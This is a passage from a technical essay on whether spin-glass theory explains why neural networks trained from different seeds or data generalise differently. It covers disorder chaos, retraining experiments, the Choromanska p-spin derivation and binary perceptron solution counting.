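where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $N$, $p$ or $\beta$. The fraction $p$ can even shrink as the system grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than $1/\ln N$. Above the transition temperature the result is unsurprising, because two replicas have almost no overlap there even with identical couplings. Below it, such replicas can have a substantial overlap, which the change destroys.

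The bound shrinks very slowly as $N$ grows. For a million spins, $p=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, it would be about 2.2 even if $C$ were 1, which is uninformative because $R^2$ can never exceed 1. For couplings that are mixed rather than replaced, Chatterjee proves a stronger bound that falls as a power of $N$. *On the energy landscape of the mixed even p-spin model* (Chen, Handschy and Lerman, 2016) extends disorder chaos to zero temperature, with or without an external field, for a class of models that includes Sherrington-Kirkpatrick.

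Disorder chaos also implies that many near-optimal states exist. If the couplings change slightly, a low-energy configuration for the new couplings also has nearly the lowest energy under the original ones, but chaos makes it almost unrelated to the original lowest state. Other small, independent changes give further configurations, all nearly unrelated to one another. Chatterjee uses this connection to prove that the number of such configurations tends to infinity with $N$. The guaranteed number is only $(\ln N)^{1/8}$, or 1.4 for a million spins, but Chen and colleagues later proved that the number is exponentially large.

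The reasoning also runs in the other direction, from many states to chaos. According to McKenna and Wu, physicists expect chaos because a glass has exponentially many nearly unrelated states of almost equal energy, so a slight change in the couplings can make one of them the new lowest state. Neither result shows that the barriers required by premise 1 exist. Chatterjee warns that an isolated low-energy configuration need not represent a valley.

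### Seeds, training sets and batches

The translation to learning depends on what stays fixed.

| In the glass | In learning | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| New replica, same couplings | New seed, same training set | Variation between replicas |
| Slightly changed couplings | A few examples removed, replaced or relabelled | Disorder chaos, if the change is nearly complete |
| Entirely new couplings | New training set from the same source | Variation between samples |

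Changing the seed changes a run's starting point and noise, but the loss remains the same function of the weights. Differences between seeds, however large, are therefore not evidence of disorder chaos.

Stochastic gradient descent complicates this slightly, because each step uses only a batch of examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the choice of batch as a random variable. In simplified notation, each step is

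$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\cdot\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{n\in S_t}\nabla\ell_n(w_t).$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the network's weights at step $t$, $\eta_t$ sets the step size, $S_t$ is the random batch, $|S_t|$ is the number of examples in it, and $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss of the current batch, as if the couplings changed at every step. Two runs with different data orders therefore go through different sequences of these temporary couplings.

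The average of the batch losses is still the loss on the whole training set, so the batches act more like noise than like a new set of couplings. Removing an example has a lasting effect because it is then missing from every pass through the data. If a network fits every example exactly with squared loss, the slope is zero on every batch and the noise vanishes, but the missing example can still affect where the run ends. The analogy between training data and couplings is weaker for a model that sees each example only once, since no set of couplings then acts on it repeatedly.

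### Retraining on altered data

The most recent of these experiments altered the data heavily. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule enters the brain. For each run, they drew a new training set of the original size at random from the old one, allowing repeats. Two such sets have about 40% of the original examples in common. Two retrained networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules, which is called prediction churn.

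Differences in the training data caused most of the churn. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the predictions of five networks trained from different seeds on the same resampled set, churn changed by at most 0.6 points on eight of the nine datasets. It would have fallen sharply if differences between seeds had been the main cause. Averaging five networks trained on different resampled sets reduced churn by 40% to 54%.

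Churn this high is still far from disorder chaos. On one dataset, where the networks were about 78% accurate, two networks disagreed on 16% of the molecules. If their errors had fallen on molecules at random, they would have disagreed on about 34%. Churn also did not rise with the amount of data, although chaos would suggest a rise when the same fraction of the data is altered. It was 18.2% with 200 training molecules, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with 968. This comparison across data sizes is only a partial test, since the network stayed the same size.

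Changes to the training data that are closer in size to the small changes in the theory have small effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks, and ask how that distribution shifts when an example is removed. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts it so slightly that detecting the shift takes many runs. Earlier studies had reported that standard methods could not predict this effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute that failure to the noise between seeds, which hides the effect.

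Fixing the random seed removes the noise that comes from training with different seeds. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give each training example a weight of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. They compute how a trained model's loss on a test example would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then add up the responses for a random 1% of the training data to predict the effect of removing it. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 across removed subsets. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97.

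This method would fail if training responded chaotically to changes in the data, because the effect of removing many examples would have no simple relation to the effects of removing each one. However, Ilyas and Engstrom restrict the method to training procedures that respond smoothly to the data, and note that many standard ones do not. One of their remedies is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. Their experiments show that training can avoid a chaotic response to the data, not that it usually does.

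The most direct comparison between new data and new seeds is in an older paper, *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), the research behind the AIhub article on disagreement. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed in either their initial weights, the order of the data or the data themselves (two halves of a dataset with no images in common). For networks with a test error of 10%, their results imply the following rates.

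| What differs between the two runs | Typical disagreement at 10% test error |
|---|---|
| Initial weights or order of the data | 7.7% to 10% |
| All the training images | 10% to 11.1% |

Replacing the entire training set therefore changed the predictions only a little more than reseeding did. In a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, if all the couplings were replaced, the old and new lowest states would overlap no more than expected by chance. The two cases differ because the new couplings are unrelated to the old ones, whereas two sets of labelled photographs reflect the same relation between images and labels.

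Benchmark scores are a poorer guide. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that resampling the data was the largest source of variance in scores, and that initial weights generally contributed less than half as much. But it found that the limited size of the test sets largely explained the variance from resampling. Much of that variance may therefore reveal little about the networks.

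None of these experiments shows chaos in the physicists' sense. Removing one training example barely shifts the distribution of outcomes, removing 1% of the examples can have an almost perfectly predictable effect, and replacing the whole training set adds little to the effect of changing the seed.

### A large response without a glass

Some individual training examples matter a great deal. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point greatly increased the spread of predictions between runs but barely changed their mean. A likely explanation is that the point had constrained the function in a region where the other data left it underspecified.

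The two-feature model shows how strong such an effect can be. Its training examples all have $x_1=x_2$, so they determine only the sum of the two weights. If we add one example with inputs (1, 0) and label 1, the only exact fit is $w=(1,0)$, and training eventually reaches it from every seed. If we change that example's label to 0, training reaches $w=(0,1)$ from every seed instead. Changing one label therefore reduces the overlap between the old and new weights from 1 to 0 and changes the prediction on (1, 0) from 1 to 0.

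The loss is convex, with a single minimum, both before and after the relabelling. A drastic response to one well-placed example is therefore not evidence of a glass, and neither is a difference between seeds. Disorder chaos, by contrast, is a response to small random changes in the couplings, and it becomes stronger as the system grows.

### Why weights could be chaotic when predictions are not

Accurate networks cannot respond chaotically on familiar data. Two networks can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong, so if each has a test error of $\varepsilon$, they disagree on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the inputs, however different their training sets were. Any chaos would have to be confined to these errors.

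A related idea in learning theory is stability, which measures how much a training procedure's results depend on individual examples. Under the definition in *Stacking and stability* (2019), a procedure has hypothesis stability $\beta$ if removing any one example changes the loss on a fresh input by at most $\beta$ on average. (This $\beta$ is not an inverse temperature.) The version in *Train on Validation* (2018) replaces a training example $z_i$ with a fresh example $z$ and measures the change in loss on $z_i$.

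This version has a direct link to generalisation. Let $f_T$ be the network trained on the original set $T$, and $f_{T^{(i)}}$ the network trained after the replacement. Since $f_{T^{(i)}}$ has never seen $z_i$, its average loss on $z_i$ is the ordinary test loss. The average loss of $f_T$ on $z_i$ is the training loss. Averaging over training sets and over the choice of $i$ gives

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_{T^{(i)}},z_i)-\ell(f_T,z_i)\bigr]=\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}.$$

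Suppose a classifier fits all its training images and has a 5% test error. If we replace one training image and retrain, the new classifier gets the old image wrong only 5% of the time on average. If its answers on replaced images were unrelated to the correct labels, its test error would be no better than guessing.

Stability concerns losses and the bound of $2\varepsilon$ concerns predictions, so neither restricts the weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, for example, can make its weights look unrelated to the old ones without changing the function. Something similar happens in lattice spin glasses. In the Edwards-Anderson model, a small change in the couplings can reverse about half of the spins, but Chatterjee proves that the bond overlap, which compares whether neighbouring spins agree or disagree, stays above zero on average. In the two-group example, every pair of spins within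 a group still agrees after the change, even though the overlap of the whole configuration has fallen to zero. The retraining experiments above measured predictions or losses, so they don't show whether small changes to the data cause chaos in the weights.

They also don't settle what happens on shifted data. Where a network is wrong half the time, the bound of $2\varepsilon$ allows any amount of disagreement, and Prastalo and Jablonka note that their churn rates do not describe stability under such shifts. A test for chaos there would train many networks with different seeds on the original data and many on a slightly altered copy, then check whether predictions on the shifted inputs differ more between the two groups than within them. It would also need to repeat the comparison with larger networks and datasets, since chaos should grow stronger with size.

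## Writing a network's loss as a spin-glass energy

The most direct support for premise 1 would be a proof that a network's loss is a spin-glass energy, because the counts of metastable states would then apply to it. Choromanska and colleagues came closest, by simplifying a network until its loss became the energy of the spherical $p$-spin model. Other papers also build spin glasses from networks, but some vary something other than the weights, and their results concern different questions.

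### What varies and what stays fixed

| What varies (the spins) | What stays fixed (the couplings) | What two replicas represent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training data | Two training runs |
| Activity of the units | Weights of one network | Two patterns of activity in that network |
| Inputs | Weights of one untrained network | Two inputs to that network |

Only the top row matches the puzzle about seeds.

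Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, turned each unit of a network into a ±1 spin and used the weights between units as couplings. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, and the result is a layered version of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, with a glass phase at low temperature. They then trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and recomputed the couplings after each pass through the data. The glass phase soon disappeared, and just below the temperature at which the spins freeze, it was replaced by a single state and the same state with every spin flipped. The method works only near that temperature, so colder systems could have more states.

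Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, builds a similar system from a network and draws 1,000 replicas at each of several temperatures. The paper then plots the average size of the overlap between the replicas' patterns of activity. The curves differed more among ten networks trained on the same task than among repeated samplings of one network. They also began to rise only after training loss and test accuracy had levelled off. The curves may therefore reveal differences between trained networks that loss and accuracy do not show.

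These spin glasses cannot explain where differences in generalisation come from. Training from two seeds produces two sets of weights, and so two different spin glasses. The states of each glass are patterns of activity inside one trained network, and their number has no known link to the number of solutions that training could have reached. An ordinary network does not settle into these states, because it computes each layer once, from input to output, whereas the spins influence each other in both directions.

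*Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (Winer and Hanin, 2025) treats the output of a network with fixed random weights as the energy, so the low-energy configurations are the inputs that make this output extremely negative. With one hidden layer and a sine activation function, these inputs show full replica symmetry breaking. With the more common ReLU and tanh functions, Winer and Hanin found replica symmetry at every temperature they examined. Deep networks with suitably scaled activation functions also appeared replica symmetric. The tanh networks still seemed to have many local minima, with one clearly dominant. This construction has no training set and no training, so the results do not bear directly on differences between seeds.

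### A network as a sum over paths

Choromanska and colleagues start from a network of ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. For example, a network might have two inputs, $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit computes $x_1+2x_2=5$, so it is active and outputs 5. The second computes $-x_1+x_2=-2$, so it outputs zero. If the output unit gives these units weights of 2 and 4, the network's output is $2\times5+4\times0=10$.

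The network's output can also be written as a sum over the paths from an input to the output unit. Each path whose units are all active contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the path.

| Path | Input × weights | Product | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, first hidden unit | 3 × 1 × 2 | 6 | Yes |
| $x_2$, first hidden unit | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 | Yes |
| $x_1$, second hidden unit | 3 × (−1) × 4 | −12 | No |
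| $x_2$, second hidden unit | 1 × 1 × 4 | 4 | No |

For a network with $d$ inputs, $H$ layers of weights and $\gamma$ paths from each input, the output is

$$Y=q\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma}X_{ij}A_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{H}w_{ij}^{(k)},$$

where $X_{ij}$ is the input at the start of a path, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not, the $w_{ij}^{(k)}$ are the weights along it, and $q$ is a scaling constant.

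This formula is exact, and it already resembles the $p$-spin energy, in which each term is a random coupling multiplied by $p$ spins. It differs in that many paths share the same input and that the switches $A_{ij}$ depend on both the inputs and the weights.

### From paths to the $p$-spin model

Choromanska and colleagues remove these differences with five assumptions.

1. **Independent inputs.** The input at the start of each path is a separate draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example above, $x_1$ starts two paths, so it would have two unrelated values.
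2. **Random switches.** Every path is active with the same probability $\rho$, regardless of the input. Averaging over the switches replaces each $A_{ij}$ with $\rho$.
3. **Redundancy.** A network with far fewer distinct weights would make nearly the same predictions. If it classifies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs differently, the labels from the two networks have a correlation of at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/(1+2\varepsilon)$, or 0.82 for $\varepsilon=0.05$.
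4. **Uniformity.** The distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so every ordered product of $H$ of them occurs about equally often. If the frequencies can be off by a factor of $c$, the proof guarantees a correlation of only $1/c^2$ with the perfectly even case, or 0.25 for $c=2$.
5. **A sphere.** The squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

The number of distinct weights, $\Lambda$, is then set to the $H$-th root of the number of paths, so that each ordered product occurs exactly once. The last step deals with the loss. If the correct outputs are $+S$ and $-S$, where $S$ is the largest output the network can produce, the absolute error is either $S-Y$ or $S+Y$. Both are linear in $Y$, and because the Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, the sign makes no difference. Apart from constants, the loss is

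$$L(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i^2=1 .$$

This is the energy of the spherical model with $p=H$ and $\Lambda$ spins.

The derivation drastically simplifies the network. A network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units and one output has 542,300 weights and 117.6 million paths. Its spin glass has only about 490 variables, the cube root of the number of paths, and replaces the 784 pixel values with 117.6 million independent couplings. With the exponent of 0.013 per spin for $p=3$, the average number of minima would be roughly 650, again ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. The derivation predicts that the number of minima grows exponentially as networks widen, but it does not predict an astronomical number for a network of this size.

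### The predicted band and the experiments

Choromanska and colleagues infer from the narrow band of minima in the spherical model with $p\ge3$ that training a large network easily gets past the saddles above the band and ends at a minimum almost as good as the best. Reaching the lowest minimum would take exponentially long, and they argue that it would often lead to overfitting.

Choromanska and colleagues tested this picture on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. For each of several widths, they trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer from different random starting weights. The final training losses ranged from roughly 1.0 to 1.6 with 2 hidden units, but nearly all were between 0.065 and 0.069 with 250. Simulations of the spin glass itself showed a similar narrowing as the number of spins increased from 25 to 500. To check that the networks had not stopped at poor saddles, the researchers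 counted the downhill directions at the smaller networks' solutions. These were at most on the order of 1% of all directions.

This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so the derivation gives $p=2$, for which the spherical model has only two minima. The narrow range of losses in these networks therefore cannot come from the exponentially many minima of the models with $p\ge3$. A shrinking spread is also common in large systems that average over many small random contributions.

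Sagun and colleagues also ran experiments on networks with two hidden layers, for which the derivation gives $p=3$. The standard deviation of the number of test errors between runs again fell as the networks grew, from 11.3 with 50 units in each hidden layer to 5.2 with 1,200. They suggest that networks and spin glasses are both cases of some more general phenomenon, but they do not regard the two systems as mathematically analogous, because weights in a network and spins in a glass have different patterns of connection.

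### Equal test loss and different behaviour

Choromanska and colleagues set out to explain why repeated runs perform about equally well, which is almost the opposite of explaining why they generalise differently. Their measurements also indicate that the depth of a minimum matters little in wide networks.

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between training and test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

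The squares of these correlations show that training loss accounts for about 58% of the variation in test loss with 25 units, but only 17% with 500. Some decline is expected, because the training losses become so similar. Still, most of the remaining differences in test loss between wide networks must come from something other than the height of their minima.

Networks with equal test loss can behave very differently under a shift. Suppose 95% of test photographs show day scenes and 5% show night scenes. One network is wrong on 5% of each kind, while another is wrong on 4% of the day scenes and 24% of the night scenes. Both have a test error of 5%, but the second makes almost five times as many errors on night scenes. The ResNet-50 runs that D'Amour and colleagues tested on pixelated photographs differed in this way. Choromanska and colleagues did not test their networks on shifted data,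 so their results are not evidence for or against such differences.

The simplified model does have implications for new inputs, because its couplings are the inputs. A new example is simply a new set of independent couplings. On such an example, the output of any fixed set of weights is a Gaussian variable with mean zero. The expected test loss is therefore the same for every point on the sphere, whether or not it is a minimum. If the weights of two solutions have an overlap of $R$, their outputs on a new example have a correlation of $R^H$, and they give opposite labels with probability

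$$\frac1\pi\arccos\bigl(R^H\bigr).$$

For $H=3$, this is 24% at an overlap of 0.9, 46% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. Most pairs of stationary points in the $p$-spin model are nearly perpendicular, so two runs that ended at unrelated minima would agree about half the time, as expected by chance.

In this sense the model satisfies premise 3, since separate states predict differently. But each network would be right only half the time, because the labels have no relation to the inputs. Runs of the model differ only because there is nothing to learn, whereas real image classifiers differ despite having learned much of the same rule.

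### What the simplification leaves out

In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, three of the original authors, call the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and ask whether some of them can be dropped. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), Kawaguchi points out that the correct labels have disappeared from the final formula, so the loss would be the same whatever the labels were. The nonlinear function has disappeared too.

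In a real network, extra examples can rule out solutions that fit the earlier ones, as the single added example did in the two-feature model. In the $p$-spin version, averaging the loss over $P$ independent examples only averages $P$ independent sets of Gaussian couplings. This shrinks the energy by a factor of $\sqrt P$ but leaves the expected number of minima unchanged, so the model is a poor guide to which solutions a training set leaves open.

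Kawaguchi showed that the choice of assumptions matters a great deal. He kept only the two assumptions about the switches, in a weaker form where paths are active at random with equal probability, independently of the inputs and weights. He allowed paths to share inputs, kept the labels and used squared error. Averaging over the switches then gives a deep linear network, which multiplies the input by a product of weight matrices. He proved that every local minimum of this network's loss is a global minimum, under mild conditions on the data.

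These conditions also mean that all the global minima compute the same function, because the best linear fit to the data is unique. Every run that reached a minimum would therefore give identical predictions, whereas in the $p$-spin version, which simplifies the same kind of network, runs with different seeds disagree at random. Kawaguchi's version also has random switches, so random switches alone cannot produce the $p$-spin version's band of separate minima.

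His model is no more realistic a description of what a trained network computes, since real networks are not linear. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) note in a review of the theory that even wide nonlinear networks can have suboptimal local minima under certain assumptions. The absence of poor minima in the linear model therefore does not establish whether premise 1 holds for real networks.

### Solutions with zero loss

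An overparameterised network also lacks the frustration of the $p$-spin model. When training fits every example, it has reached the lowest possible loss rather than stopping in a higher band of minima. The layered structure of the $p$-spin landscape may still describe regions that training passed through, but the theorem about that structure does not apply to the set of exact fits.

Sagun and colleagues tested whether training reaches zero loss when a zero-loss solution is known to exist. They trained a "teacher" network on half of the MNIST training images, then used it to label the other half with its probabilities for each digit. A "student" network of the same size or larger can copy the teacher exactly, but the students stopped at a training loss of about 0.017. Sagun and colleagues took this to be the counterpart of the band in the spin glass.

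A simpler explanation may be that part or all of the apparent floor comes from the teacher's uncertainty. They trained the teacher with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probabilities for the correct label. If they also used it for the students, the lowest possible loss is above zero. For example, if the teacher gives an image a 90% chance of being a 6 and a 10% chance of being a 0, a student that copies it perfectly still has a cross-entropy of 0.325.

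The shape of the landscape around a solution also differs. Kawaguchi notes that without the spherical constraint, there can be uncountably many local minima, because they can form continuous sets, so counting isolated minima makes little sense. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, add that the Hessians of real networks have several very large eigenvalues and many near zero. The eigenvalues of the random matrices behind the $p$-spin results instead follow a smooth semicircular distribution, which has neither feature.

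### Testing and relaxing the assumptions

Baskerville and colleagues also tested the assumption about random switches. If it were accurate, every ReLU unit in a network would be active on nearly the same share of inputs. The shares were roughly equal in untrained fully connected networks with random inputs, but varied widely from unit to unit after training on MNIST to at least 97% accuracy. The assumption is thus less accurate for trained networks, which are the ones the seed puzzle concerns. In untrained networks, replacing Gaussian inputs with real digits made little difference to the share of units active on each input.

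Another problem is that the switches change as the weights move. A spin glass has fixed couplings, but changing one weight in a ReLU network can turn whole paths on or off, which alters the terms that the other weights multiply. Training also gives the weights structure. Barney and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues of the weight matrix separated from the rest as their networks learned, which would be surprising if training left the weights evenly scattered over the connections.

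Baskerville and colleagues' main result removes the restriction to ReLU. They approximate any reasonable nonlinear function with straight pieces and treat the choice of piece as random. This adds a non-random term to the $p$-spin energy, but the number of stationary points still grows at the same exponential rate, and only the factors in front of the exponential change. They also extend the derivation to networks with several outputs and to cross-entropy loss.

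They conclude that the derivation evidently does not depend on one particular nonlinear function. They also see this as a weakness, because the choice of function can greatly affect how well real networks train, and a theory whose main prediction does not depend on that choice leaves out something important. The extension still assumes Gaussian inputs, independent switches and evenly spread weights, so it does not answer Kawaguchi's objections. The thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) extends the approach to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other.

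*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still describes the assumptions behind the spin-glass analogy as unverified for practical architectures. The derivation gives premise 1 little support because it shows only that a network's loss could resemble a spin-glass energy if the data were random and the paths independent, not that a trained network's loss does resemble one.

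Other researchers study simpler problems that keep what is lost when a whole network is turned into a $p$-spin model. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (2019) adds a hidden correct answer to a random landscape and counts stationary points by their loss and their overlap with that answer. Two minima with the same loss can then differ in how closely they match the answer, a distinction that the $p$-spin version of a network cannot capture. *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models* (2019) keeps the data and the nonlinear function but reduces the network to a single unit. Researchers can then use the Kac-Rice formula to count the stationary points of an actual training loss rather than those of a spin-glass substitute.

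## Perceptrons, where the solutions can be counted

Mathematicians have proved something close to premise 1 for the binary perceptron, a single unit whose weights can only be +1 or −1. It can have exponentially many zero-error solutions, nearly all of them isolated from one another. Physicists can also calculate how often these solutions are wrong on new inputs. The model therefore offers the strongest case for the spin-glass explanation, but practical algorithms don't find the isolated solutions.

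### Gardner's volume

A perceptron outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its $N$ inputs. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, distinguishes the binary perceptron from the spherical one, whose weights are real numbers with squares that add up to $N$. With $\alpha N$ training examples, the number of binary weight vectors that make no errors is

$$Z=\sum_{w\in\{-1,+1\}^N}\;\prod_{\mu=1}^{\alpha N}\Theta\bigl(y^\mu\, w\cdot\xi^\mu\bigr),$$

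where $\Theta$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. In the spherical case, an integral over the sphere replaces the sum. $Z$ is called the Gardner volume, after Elizabeth Gardner, who first studied it with the replica trick in the 1980s.

Isolated solutions can appear with as few as three weights. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), both labelled +1. Four of the eight weight vectors classify the first example correctly.

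| Weights | Sum for (1, 1, 1) | Sum for (−1, 1, −1) | Fits both? | Output for a new input (1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 3 | −1 | No | −1 |
| + + − | 1 | 1 | Yes | +1 |
| + − + | 1 | −3 | No | +1 |
| − + + | 1 | 1 | Yes | −1 |

The two solutions differ in two weights and disagree on the new input. Changing either weight alone causes an error. If the weights could take any real values, the straight path from (1, 1, −1) to (−1, 1, 1) would keep both sums at exactly 1, so there would be no barrier. The output for the new input would still switch from +1 to −1 a quarter of the way along. The restriction to ±1 therefore isolates the solutions but does not cause their disagreement.

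The same holds for spherical perceptrons of any size. Each example rules out half of the sphere, and the remaining region is convex, so all the solutions belong to one connected state.

The storage capacity is the largest $\alpha$ at which a perceptron can still fit examples with random labels. It is 2 for the spherical perceptron and about 0.833 for the binary one. Averaging the number of solutions over training sets gives the wrong capacity in the binary case. Each random example rules out half of the remaining weight vectors on average, which leaves $2^{N(1-\alpha)}$ of the original $2^N$ and suggests a capacity of 1. A few unusual training sets dominate this average, as they can in counts of metastable states. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted 0.833 in 1989, and mathematicians took more than three decades to prove it.

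### Learning from a teacher

Random labels leave nothing to generalise. In the teacher-student set-up, a second perceptron with hidden weights $w^T$, the teacher, supplies the labels. If the student's weights have an overlap of $R=w\cdot w^T/N$ with the teacher's, the student gives the wrong label for a new random input with probability

$$\varepsilon=\frac1\pi\arccos R .$$

The replica equations for binary weights give the following values for large $N$. A typical solution is one drawn at random from all the zero-error solutions.

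| | 0.5 examples per weight | 1 example per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Number of zero-error solutions | $e^{0.37N}$ | $e^{0.11N}$ |
| Error of a typical solution | 41% | 31% |
| Disagreement between two typical solutions | 41% | 31% |
| Error of a majority vote of all solutions | 32% | 23% |

The second and third rows are equal because the teacher is a zero-error solution whose weights are as random as the student's. A typical solution is therefore about as far from the teacher as from another typical solution. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement and test error are also nearly equal in trained image classifiers.

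Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* that typical solutions in this set-up and the teacher are isolated at every $\alpha$. Above about 1.245 examples per weight, the teacher is the only solution. Below that, if training picked zero-error solutions at random, separate runs would end in separate states and disagree on many new inputs, so premises 1 to 3 would all hold.

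Premise 4 would still not follow, because how often two solutions disagree depends only on their overlap. Two spherical perceptrons with the same overlap would disagree equally often, even though the solutions of the spherical perceptron form a single state.

### Dense clusters and local entropy

A few algorithms quickly find zero-error solutions for large binary perceptrons with random labels. Baldassi and colleagues report that the best ones succeed with up to 0.69 to 0.75 examples per weight. Simulated annealing, which imitates slow cooling, takes time that grows exponentially with $N$. If all solutions were isolated, the fast algorithms should have failed too.

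The researchers started random walks from solutions found by a simple algorithm called SBPI, changing one weight at a time and accepting only changes that kept the training error at zero. The walks travelled distances proportional to $N$, which would be impossible from an isolated solution.

To describe such regions, Baldassi and colleagues introduced the local entropy. Let $\mathcal N(w,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from a reference solution $w$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. The local entropy is the average of

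$$\frac1N\ln\mathcal N(w,d)$$

over reference solutions and training sets. A positive value at arbitrarily small $d$ means that $w$ lies in a dense cluster with exponentially many members.

If every solution counts equally, isolated ones dominate this average and hide the clusters. Baldassi and colleagues therefore weighted each reference solution by $\mathcal N(w,d)^y$. Setting $y=0$ weights all solutions equally, and a larger $y$ favours those with more neighbours. They increased $y$ until the calculated number of suitable reference solutions no longer grew exponentially with $N$.

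With random labels, this calculation revealed dense clusters at every $\alpha$ below the capacity. At a small distance from a cluster's core, the number of solutions grows with $N$ at almost the same exponential rate as the number of all weight vectors at that distance. With 1,000 weights, for example, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to change ten of them. Above about 0.77 examples per weight, the calculation breaks down in a way that Baldassi and colleagues take as a sign that the dense cores become isolated from each other. The best algorithms reach their limit slightly below this ratio.

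Clustered solutions also generalise better when a teacher perceptron labels the examples. Their calculated error lies between that of a majority vote and that of a typical solution, which are 32% and 41% at 0.5 examples per weight. SBPI's measured errors closely match those calculated for the clusters' cores, so a calculation based on typical solutions would overestimate this algorithm's error.

### Proofs of isolation

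Most of the early proofs concern the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each random input $\xi^\mu$ imposes the condition $|w\cdot\xi^\mu|\le\kappa\sqrt N$. This model has no labels to predict, so it cannot give a generalisation error, but its solutions are easier to count. If $p$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, the typical number of solutions is about

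$$e^{N(\ln2+\alpha\ln p)} .$$

For $\kappa=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $N=1000$, the formula gives about $10^{135}$ solutions. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved the formula and showed that typical solutions are isolated, assuming a property of one function that they had checked only numerically. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved that typical solutions are isolated by a different method the same year.

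The proof of isolation starts by fixing one solution and counting the others around it. On average, the number of solutions that differ from it in a fraction $\beta$ of the weights is about

$$\exp\Bigl\{N\Bigl[H(\beta)+\alpha\ln\frac{q(\beta)}{p}\Bigr]\Bigr\},\qquad H(\beta)=-\beta\ln\beta-(1-\beta)\ln(1-\beta),$$

where $q(\beta)$ is the probability that both weight vectors satisfy the same condition. The term $H(\beta)$ counts the candidates, and the other term accounts for those that violate a condition. For small $\beta$, $H(\beta)$ is about $\beta\ln(1/\beta)$, but the loss is proportional to $\sqrt\beta$, which is larger. The exponent is therefore negative near the fixed solution. With $\kappa=\alpha=1$ it becomes positive only at $\beta\approx0.011$, so in a system of 1,000 weights the nearest other solution is typically at least about 11 changes away.

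Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, extended the result to the original perceptron with random labels. They proved that at every $\alpha$ where solutions exist, a typical solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to $N$. Their proof treats the number of examples as random, an idea that the AI model GPT-6 proposed. They also explain why even the smallest change to a solution can break it. Every weight affects every example, and about $\sqrt N$ examples are so close to being misclassified that changing one weight could misclassify any of them.

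Physicists call this arrangement frozen one-step replica symmetry breaking. In the symmetric model, though, two randomly chosen solutions almost always have an overlap near zero. $P(q)$ therefore has a single spike despite the many isolated states, as in the random energy model at $T\approx0.71$.

### Which solutions algorithms find

The survey *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) calls the perceptron a "curious case" because its solutions are isolated and yet efficient algorithms exist. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that rare clusters can explain this when $\alpha$ is small. The symmetric model then has a cluster that spans the whole space of weight vectors and whose members are connected by single weight changes. An algorithm based on repeated majority votes finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to $N^2$. The original model has clusters almost as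 wide, and the same kind of algorithm reaches them.

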